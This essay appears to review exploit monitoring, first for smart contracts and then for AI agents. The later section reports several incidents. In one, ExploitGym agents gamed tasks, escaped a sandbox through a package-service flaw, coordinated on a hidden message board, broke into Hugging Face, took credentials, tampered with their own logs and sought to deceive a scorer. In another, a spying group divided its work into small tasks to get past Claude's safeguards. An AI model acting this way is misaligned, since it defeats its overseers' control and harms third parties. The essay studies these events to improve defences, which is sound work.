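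Security audits done in advance may have helped more. Attackers had hit 4 per cent of the services that had paid for an audit and 15 per cent of those that hadn't. The comparison is rough, because services that pay for audits may also be more careful in other ways.

### Limits learned from ordinary transactions

A smart contract can check an invariant itself and cancel any transaction that breaks it. A cancelled transaction moves no money, so the check doesn't have to be faster than the attacker.

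*Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how many past exploits such checks would have stopped. The study covered 27 exploits from 2020 to 2022, which affected 42 contracts and each caused a loss above $300,000. Its tool, Trace2Inv, starts from 23 templates, such as "no withdrawal is larger than *X*" or "only these accounts may use this function". It fills in the templates using the first 70 per cent of a contract's pre-attack transactions. The study then used the other 30 per cent to count how many honest transactions each check would have blocked.

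The contract enforces these learned limits as it would any invariant, but, like an anomaly detector, they describe past behaviour rather than what the designers intended.

| Check | Exploits blocked, out of 27 | Fully blocked even if the attacker knows of the check | Honest transactions blocked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a transaction's computing budget | 18 | 0 | 2.4% |
| No use of the function by other programs | 15 | 15 | 0.2% |
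| Combination chosen to block the most exploits | 23 | 20 | 3.99% |
| Combination chosen for few false alarms | 20 | 18 | 0.28% |

A detection rate alone can mislead, as the first row shows. No single check blocked more exploits than the limit on computing, but Chen and colleagues judged that an informed attacker could easily get round it. Both combinations are much harder to get round. For comparison, an older detector, TxSpector, recognised only 7 of the 27 exploits and flagged 15.3 per cent of honest transactions.

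The results support Denning's hypothesis that exploits involve abnormal use. For example, Harvest Finance lost $33.8 million in 2020 through a transaction that made the largest withdrawal in the history of the contract Chen and colleagues examined. The transaction also needed more computing than any before it. A monitor could have detected both anomalies without understanding the flaw.

Trace2Inv also flagged two transactions that its designers first counted as false alarms but found, on investigation, to be thefts. Each was earlier than any reported theft from the same service. These two are better evidence for the claim than the 20 or 23 blocked exploits, because nobody had chosen the templates with these thefts in mind.

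All 27 main exploits came after the data the tool learned from. But Chen and colleagues already knew of these exploits when they selected the templates, some of which came from audits as late as 2023. They also picked the best combinations by their scores on the same 27 exploits. They did not test the finished tool on later exploits, on which it would probably have scored lower.

False alarms would also matter in daily use. Indexed Finance's contract handled 20,641 transactions before its exploit. At its average false-alarm rate of 0.28 per cent, the more selective combination would have blocked about 58 honest transactions for that one attack. Chen and colleagues examined ten honest transactions that this combination blocked and found that the users could not have avoided the check in any of them by simple means such as splitting the payment.

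### Rules written after the attack

Rules are hard to learn from a contract's history when that history is short. In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) had people write the rules instead. Two researchers worked on each case independently for up to eight hours, using the contract's code and published accounts of the attack. They produced a working rule for 28 Ethereum exploits. For six of these, the researchers found no earlier use of the vulnerable function, so a tool like Trace2Inv would have had nothing to learn from.

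Even with a full description of each exploit, the researchers could write a working rule for only 28 of the 53 attacks (53 per cent). All 28 rules blocked their attacks, but this was a condition for including them. The researchers attribute the 25 failures to their limited knowledge of the services and the time limit, so a service's own engineers might do better.

To see how the rules would have affected honest users, Bobadilla and colleagues replayed 108,637 earlier transactions against the corrected contracts, and 98.3 per cent had the same outcome. But two contracts account for 93 per cent of those transactions. In the other contracts, the rules changed the outcome of 1,522 of 7,838 transactions, or 19 per cent.

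Some of those changes were improvements. The rules stopped earlier uses of the same flaws and several hundred trades that the services' designs did not allow. But 965 of the 1,522 came from contracts where the researchers judged that their rule was too strict. At the savings service Yearn, the rule blocked 88 of 93 earlier calls. All 88 came from a program that did routine work for the service, which the researchers had not allowed for. An operator who wrote invariants from general principles could easily make the same mistake.

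Software did worse at finding these rules. Three publicly available tools recovered 2 of the 28, but a rule counted only if it exactly matched the human version, and a different rule might also have stopped the attack. Trace2Inv was not among the three tools.

### Most attacks are copies

Many attacks on smart contracts repeat earlier ones. Developers often copy code from existing services, including its flaws. *GenDetect* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 69 per cent of the attacks examined were very similar to an earlier one. *DeFiScreener* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2023 in which two services suffered almost identical attacks seven hours apart.

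To catch copies of an attack, a monitor only needs to turn the first one into a description quickly. GenDetect reduces each transaction to its financial steps, such as borrowing or exchanging, and compares these with known attacks. It scored 98 per cent on one collection of attacks, with a false positive rate of about 1 per cent. On a separate collection it was right in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for the commercial detector Forta. It also found 56 unreported attacks from the previous three years, worth a little over $1.5 million in total.

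High scores on past attacks therefore need careful interpretation, because a detector can achieve them mostly by recognising repeats. Cao and colleagues report that their tool recovered 14 of 17 attacks in what they call a "zero-day scenario" (a zero-day is a flaw that defenders do not yet know about). The tool searches contract code for resemblances to a library of past cases, so even those 14 must have had something in common with a case in that library.

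Cai and colleagues write that "no system can anticipate entirely new categories in advance", which is a fair description of their own method. But a withdrawal limit can stop a completely new type of theft if the thief has to take an unusual amount, and Trace2Inv's results suggest that this is often the case. New types of attack that take only ordinary amounts are harder to stop.

### AI agents that find the flaw first

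A monitor that reads code well may be able to find vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them. Researchers from Anthropic and the MATS research programme gave language models 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. According to CyberInsider's *AI agents simulate $4.6 million in blockchain exploits, discover two zero-days*, the models reproduced in simulation 19 of the 34 exploits that were too recent for them to have learned of in training.

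The researchers then had agents examine 2,849 new contracts with no known flaws, and the agents found two flaws. This tests the claim's third premise more directly than replaying old attacks does, since nobody could have told the agents what to look for. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports that the search cost about $3,476 with OpenAI's GPT-5 and would have earned an attacker $3,694. A thief would barely have profited, but at about $1.22 per contract, the search is a cheap inspection for a defender. Nobody knows how many flaws the agents overlooked in the other contracts.

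Other tests give quite different figures. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the best agent detected 65 per cent of the vulnerabilities in 22 real incidents that the models could not have seen in training, but no agent carried out a complete exploit. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) drew on 541 incidents, and the best scores were 37.5 per cent for detecting vulnerabilities, 43.7 per cent for exploiting them and 23.4 per cent for repairing them. The tests differ in their incidents, tools and scoring, so their results cannot be combined into one detection rate, and newer models may already do better.

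The gap between exploiting and repairing is worrying for defenders. A thief needs only one working attack, while a repair has to close the flaw without breaking anything honest users rely on. But agents do much better when someone tells them where to look. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* reports that hints from people raised exploitation scores from 62.5 to 95.8 per cent on a separate set of curated problems. An alarm about a strange transaction might serve as such a hint. In the marketplace, a monitor that had noticed the washer returns could pass them to an agent with access to the payment code, and that agent would have a good chance of finding the rounding rule.

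### When detection has to beat execution

The timing of an attack limits what a detector can achieve if it only raises warnings. A monitor that recognised every attacking contract the moment it appeared could have given a warning before the theft in at most 56 per cent of the incidents that Zhou and colleagues studied, because the others left no gap in which to act.

That 56 per cent comes from a period when attackers had little reason to hurry. Zhou and colleagues suggest that they left a gap between publishing their code and running it because no tool yet existed that could take advantage of it. Once such tools spread, attackers can publish and run their code together, and *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (2025) notes that monitors outside the blockchain then fail to respond in time. At least 18 of the 181 incidents also went through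 private channels, which hide a transaction from the public until the blockchain has accepted it.

Even with a better model, only a check inside the transaction or a delay that the contract imposes can work at that speed. Learned limits could trigger such a delay instead of a refusal. Trace2Inv's more selective combination would have delayed 20 of the 27 exploits, along with about 3 in every 1,000 honest transactions. An AI or a person could then examine each one while the money was still there. The delayed honest users would be worse off if they needed several steps to succeed together, as with loans that must be repaid within the same transaction.

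The openness of blockchains is more useful after a theft, because everyone can see where the money goes. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) puts losses from attacks on cryptocurrency at $8.74 billion for January to October 2026, including $6.36 billion from a single breach of the exchange Binance on 29 October. By one count, companies had frozen or recovered $3.03 billion of the money stolen in October, nearly half of that month's total, mostly by intercepting the Binance funds on the blockchains.

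Those totals don't measure how well monitors detect unforeseen flaws. Outside the Binance breach, Frances attributes most of the damage to stolen keys and to bridges, the services that move money between blockchains. A thief with a stolen key can send the same transactions as the owner, and a contract with no flaws will carry them out. Incidents rose from 120 in the first ten months of 2025 to 325 in the same months of 2026, yet losses excluding Binance fell by about 5 per cent. Better monitoring may have contributed to this, but attackers may also have shifted towards smaller targets.

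## What has monitoring of AI agents caught and missed?

Monitors of markets and blockchains see only what traders do. A company that runs AI agents can often see more, because many agents write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. An agent may state plainly in its chain of thought that it is about to break a rule. But Srikumar and Nguyen write that no mature system yet exists for monitoring agents in the numbers that companies are deploying, even though regulators and AI developers now agree that one is needed.

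The table lists incidents from September 2025 to August 2026. Most of the accounts come from the organisations involved, which had reasons to present themselves well. Nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed.

| What the agents did | When | Who noticed, and when | How | Was a monitor running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted about 30 organisations for a hacking group and broke into a handful | By mid-September 2025 | Anthropic, mid-September 2025 | Sustained activity | Yes |
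| Exposed private data inside Meta | March 2026 | Not reported, after two hours | Not reported | Not reported |
| Began leaving each other notes at OpenAI | 12 May 2026 | An OpenAI team, late May | Staff saw one agent doing it | Not reported |
| Took control of a shared service at OpenAI | 26 June 2026 | OpenAI, partly on 27 June and more fully on 5 July | Alerts about network scanning and then an outage | Security monitoring only |
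| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, week of 13 July | AI that combined security signals | Yes at Hugging Face, security monitoring only at OpenAI |
| Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | 13–19 July 2026 | OpenAI, 19 July | Alert about unusual use of credentials | Security monitoring only |
| Pressed a software maintainer to accept harmful code during a test | Announced 4 August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Not reported | Not reported |

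### A spying campaign divided into ordinary tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Anthropic's model, Claude, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes that the Chinese state sponsored it. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the campaign into small tasks that looked legitimate individually.

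Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. It then investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them and warning the victims. By then the group had already broken into a handful of its targets.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation counts this as a failure of monitoring, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards failed once the group had divided up the harmful work. That is true of the checks on single tasks, but Anthropic did notice the activity as a whole. Anthropic doesn't say how long the group had been at work, so nobody outside the company can judge how late it noticed.

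The case gives the claim some support, because Anthropic did not need to know what the weaknesses in other organisations' systems were to detect that Claude was exploiting them. But the group made little effort to keep its activity low. At the peak, it sent several requests a second, far more than a person could, so its activity resembled case A more than case B. A more patient group could have spread its requests over many accounts and several companies' models. Anthropic would then have seen only the part that used Claude.

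### Ten weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the most serious incident, in which agents used a flaw in a shared package service to reach the internet. OpenAI trained and tested the agents in closed environments, many of which had no internet access, but the agents could fetch software from the service. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and left their own, using the service as a message board. Agents had used the flaw to get online by 26 May.

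In June and July, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit faults in software. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody had solved, and they looked for ways to cheat. They found several unknown flaws in the package service, reached the internet again, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the incidents in the table, this one is closest to the situation that the claim describes, because many interacting agents exploited vulnerabilities that the systems' designers had not foreseen.

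In its first disclosure of the Hugging Face incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors that read chains of thought did not run on these evaluations either. The incident is therefore not a case of an AI monitor reading the agents' records and missing the exploit.

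Ordinary security monitoring was running, and it raised three alarms:

- **27 June.** A day after agents had gained administrator control of the package service, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
- **5 July.** An alert followed an outage that the agents' heavy use had caused. Investigators found an unauthorised administrator, took the service offline and rebuilt it. This also wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response had not grasped that it existed or what it meant. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day.
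- **19 July.** The security tool flagged unusual use of credentials. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations, and by the next day it had connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

An internal team had also seen an agent using the message board in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. Some OpenAI staff had noticed the board twice, although Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared it without detecting it. No one stopped the agents as a result of these sightings. Scanning a network may also have looked like part of the task in a test that asks agents to attack software.

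Side effects of the exploits, such as scanning and overload, triggered all three alarms, and none of the alarms required knowledge of the flaws. This fits Denning's hypothesis that exploits involve abnormal use. But OpenAI's timeline shows no alert between 5 and 19 July, when agents exploited new flaws, reached the internet and attacked another company. Security monitoring detected signs of the June exploit within a day but missed the more harmful one for eleven days.

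In the five hours after the last alarm, the agents went on to read 956 stored secrets and create another administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security tool, which might have let the agents interfere with a monitor that was watching them.

### The agents feared a check that did not exist

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a reason for the attack. It reports that agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers without solving their tasks. Some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way.

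OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

In the inspection game, the less an agent has to lose, the more certain detection must be to deter it from cheating. An agent with an impossible task will fail if it behaves honestly, so it has nothing more to lose by getting caught, and only certain detection would deter it. OpenAI could have changed this by rewarding agents that reported a task as impossible, and it now says it is training its models to report impossible tasks.

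An operator can't count on agents to report each other. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board once the attack was under way quickly took part. Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical in their reasoning and left. Anderson found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group, although OpenAI's account, published the same day, describes a few that disrupted the transfer of private data.

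### Two companies with half the record each

AI-assisted monitoring caught an exploit of an unforeseen vulnerability at Hugging Face. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says that language models sort its security signals to separate real threats from daily noise. The combination of several signals revealed the break-in, in which the intruders had used weaknesses in how the company processed datasets.

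Hugging Face's monitoring system caught the exploit too late to prevent all harm. Over a weekend, the agents had moved through several groups of machines, taken credentials and copied private code. Afterwards, the company changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. The company gives no false alarm rate, and one detection is not enough to estimate how many other intrusions the system would miss.

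Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. It had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open model it ran on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An operator that plans to use an outside company's model as its monitor should therefore check in advance that the model's safeguards won't block it from analysing attack logs.

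Hugging Face could reconstruct what the intruding agents had done on its machines, but it couldn't tell whose they were. They were OpenAI's, but OpenAI did not yet know what they had done. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. The two companies made the connection only on 20 July, when they compared their findings. Credentials OpenAI had found among the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced after the theft.

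### Reading 70,000 messages

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

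The reviewers received 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. No person could read all this in six days, so they had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol read it. This cost about $400,000 in computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the reviewers could only spot-check.

Wijk and colleagues found that these agents were often unreliable. They made errors that the reviewers did not notice for some time, and they tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents, so shared blind spots are possible. The reviewers noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any. Even so, they say they could not have completed an investigation of this size in the time without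 AI.

The reviewers gave a strong model almost the full record of a known incident, and it still made mistakes. A live monitor's job would be harder because nobody would have told it that anything was wrong. But it would also be easier in that the monitor would only have to notice that agents were attacking another company, which many of them said outright, rather than explain the whole incident.

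Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and they did not show when each action happened, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the timing. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, an agent had tampered with the record so that it showed something other than the true result of a command. All the cases the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, but more careful tampering would have been harder to spot.

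OpenAI says, more reassuringly, that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Anyone building a monitor would be safer assuming that an agent able to take over its own environment can also falsify whatever that environment records, so at least one copy of the log has to come from a system the agent can't reach.

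### Would reading the agents' reasoning have been enough?

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because one agent wrote that its attack on a third party was "arguably unauthorized" and then continued. A language model can flag such a sentence without any information about the flaw the agent is exploiting.

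But this was not a fair test of whether the monitor could detect unforeseen behaviour, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. OpenAI also gives no false positive rate. A monitor that alerted the team about every agent in a hacking test would also have passed, but the team would soon have ignored its alerts.

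The same method did find warnings in records from before the evaluation. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on and had begun to share more data with one another without permission. Training had sometimes rewarded this conduct because the agent completed its task.

Agents' written reasoning may become less informative to monitors. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that planned to falsify its record and supposed that its thoughts might not be logged. Agents that know their thoughts are logged may write less. Anderson warns that if a company adds a monitor while bad behaviour still earns rewards, its models may learn to behave badly in ways that the monitor doesn't detect. An operator such as the invented marketplace will never have access to the reasoning of its customers' agents.

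OpenAI has a second method, called auto-review, that relies less on the agent's candour. Another model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent takes it, and can block the action or ask the user. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company's newer monitors also read sequences of actions alongside the reasoning, looking for signs of activity such as data theft or attempts to bypass security.

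Prevention may have taken less effort than either. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, giving the models the instructions and software of its public products reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

### Agents that each watch one component

Some engineers already use agents as monitors in everyday work. Congdon (2026), in *Agentic Monitoring*, quotes a team at Anthropic that assigned a separate copy of Claude to each part of its software. Each copy reads the charts and logs for its part and looks for anything odd. The team says these agents "can detect subtle and novel issues" that its traditional alerts miss.

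Congdon built a prototype in which an agent reads a program's code and proposes what to watch, ordinary software carries out the plan, and an agent investigates whatever the software flags. He found that this gave clearer signals and used far less computing than leaving everything to an agent. He says the prototype has caught faults in systems he didn't understand at all.

He also concentrates on the period just after a change to a system, citing a rule of thumb from Google engineers that such changes cause about 70 per cent of outages. A marketplace could similarly watch refunds closely for a week after each update to its payment code. If the rounding rule had arrived in an update, refunds would at least have been under close watch when it took effect.

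These results are encouraging, but they are self-reported and include no count of misses or false alarms. They also concern faults, which nobody is trying to hide. Like a per-agent monitor, an agent that watches one component can miss an exploit that involves several components, each of which looks healthy on its own.

### What a wide monitor needs

Complete logs are the most obvious requirement, but they are hard to keep. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to check new customers' identities and credit histories. Recording every reasoning step and every message between agents would soon become impractical, and other companies would hold much of the data. They suggest recording less about harmless work, such as summarising meetings, and more about decisions on loans. Network engineers made a similar compromise when they began to record only a sample of traffic,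 such as one packet in a thousand.

Random sampling would have worked surprisingly well at OpenAI. More than 50 agents joined the July message board within a few hours. If a monitor had read a random 1 per cent of the agents' records, the chance that its sample included at least one of the first 50 would have been 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. With all 1,200 agents, the sample would have been practically certain to include at least one.

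OpenAI could have done still better by choosing which agents to watch. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. An operator can guess that agents stuck on such tasks will look for a flaw, even without foreseeing which one.

A log is of little use if nobody can tell which agent did what. OpenAI's agents set up the July message board with requests that required no login, and the reviewers traced messages to the agents that wrote them by searching the transcripts. An identifier attached to every request would have made the tracing easier. But Chan and colleagues note that an agent can create other agents, and that nobody has a reliable way to tell when this has happened. An identifier system would have to cover those agents too.

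Companies also need a way to combine their records. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it read. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had been able to search each other's alerts for matching addresses and credentials, they might have found the connection several days earlier. Rivals may still be reluctant to share records that reveal their customers or mistakes. Some agents run on rented computers with no AI company in charge of them, and Chan and colleagues suggest that the owners of those computers could help oversee them.

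Computing costs depend on how closely the monitor reads each transcript. At the reviewers' $300 per transcript, fully investigating 20,000 agents would cost $6 million, so an operator would have to limit full investigations to a few agents. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Google DeepMind, in a plan for monitoring its internal agents, expects containing and overseeing them to become increasingly costly.

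Somebody then has to judge the alarms, which can take specialist knowledge. When a monitor flags a bank's agent for rejecting a customer, the reviewer has to decide whether the rejection was defensible or discriminatory. Such reviewers are already under strain. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71 per cent among staff in security centres.

Most of all, OpenAI lacked a rule about who should stop the agents. Under its new procedure, a severe alert calls a responder at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers. With this rule in place, responders would probably have halted the evaluation after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

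The rule works because pausing a test does little harm. It would be much harder to apply in a marketplace, where it would suspend an honest customer after half an hour of doubt. Stopping an agent also may not undo what it has done. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control.

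### Privacy and power

A monitor that meets all these requirements would hold a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong. An agent that shops, books travel and answers letters for its owner leaves a detailed record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues note that a company may choose not to collect such data out of respect for its users. Srikumar and Nguyen want the shared format to include privacy rules from the start, including who may read a log and how long a company may keep it. But keeping logs only briefly limits the search for old exploits, as it does with the Consolidated Audit Trail.

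Whoever holds the combined record also gains power over everyone in it. The marketplace operator could read its rivals' buying plans in the log. Chan and colleagues mention the related danger that agents may quietly favour the companies that developed them, as some online platforms favour their own products. A company that supplied both the agents and the monitor would have a conflict of interest in reporting such favouritism.

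Chan and colleagues defend monitoring by comparing it with arrangements such as shareholders inspecting a company's accounts or citizens requesting government documents. In those cases, people with the right to give orders watch those who act for them. The comparison justifies an owner monitoring its own agent, or OpenAI monitoring its own research. It is a weaker justification for a marketplace monitoring other people's agents, and weaker still for a single body monitoring all agents.

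Outside review can limit this power, but it depends heavily on the company's cooperation, as the review at OpenAI shows. Wijk and colleagues could not collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for it. OpenAI set the period they could examine and had the right to remove confidential information from their report. They took no payment, received more data each time they returned, and say that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what they noted. A less willing company could have withheld the data or removed more from the report.

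There is also a partial technical reply to the privacy objection. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that studies how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A language model notes the topic and other features of each conversation, leaving out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations that are similar.
3. A model writes a title and a short description for each group.
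4. The system discards groups that come from too few people, and analysts see only the descriptions of the rest.

Anthropic reported that Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, and the pattern appeared only across accounts. The analysts did not need to describe the scheme to Clio in advance, so this case is a small but real success for cross-agent monitoring.

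In the marketplace, such a system might show analysts case B, a group of a thousand accounts that return washers one at a time. It would hide case A, because the privacy rule removes groups with only one member. The marketplace could catch the agent in case A by counting claims, which reveals little about anyone else.

Clio's protection is also weaker when an operator wants to act on a pattern. To close the spam accounts, someone must be able to trace a group's description back to its members. The operator could require a second person to approve each trace and keep a record of it. But if the pattern leads to a flaw in the payment code, the operator can fix it without identifying the agents.
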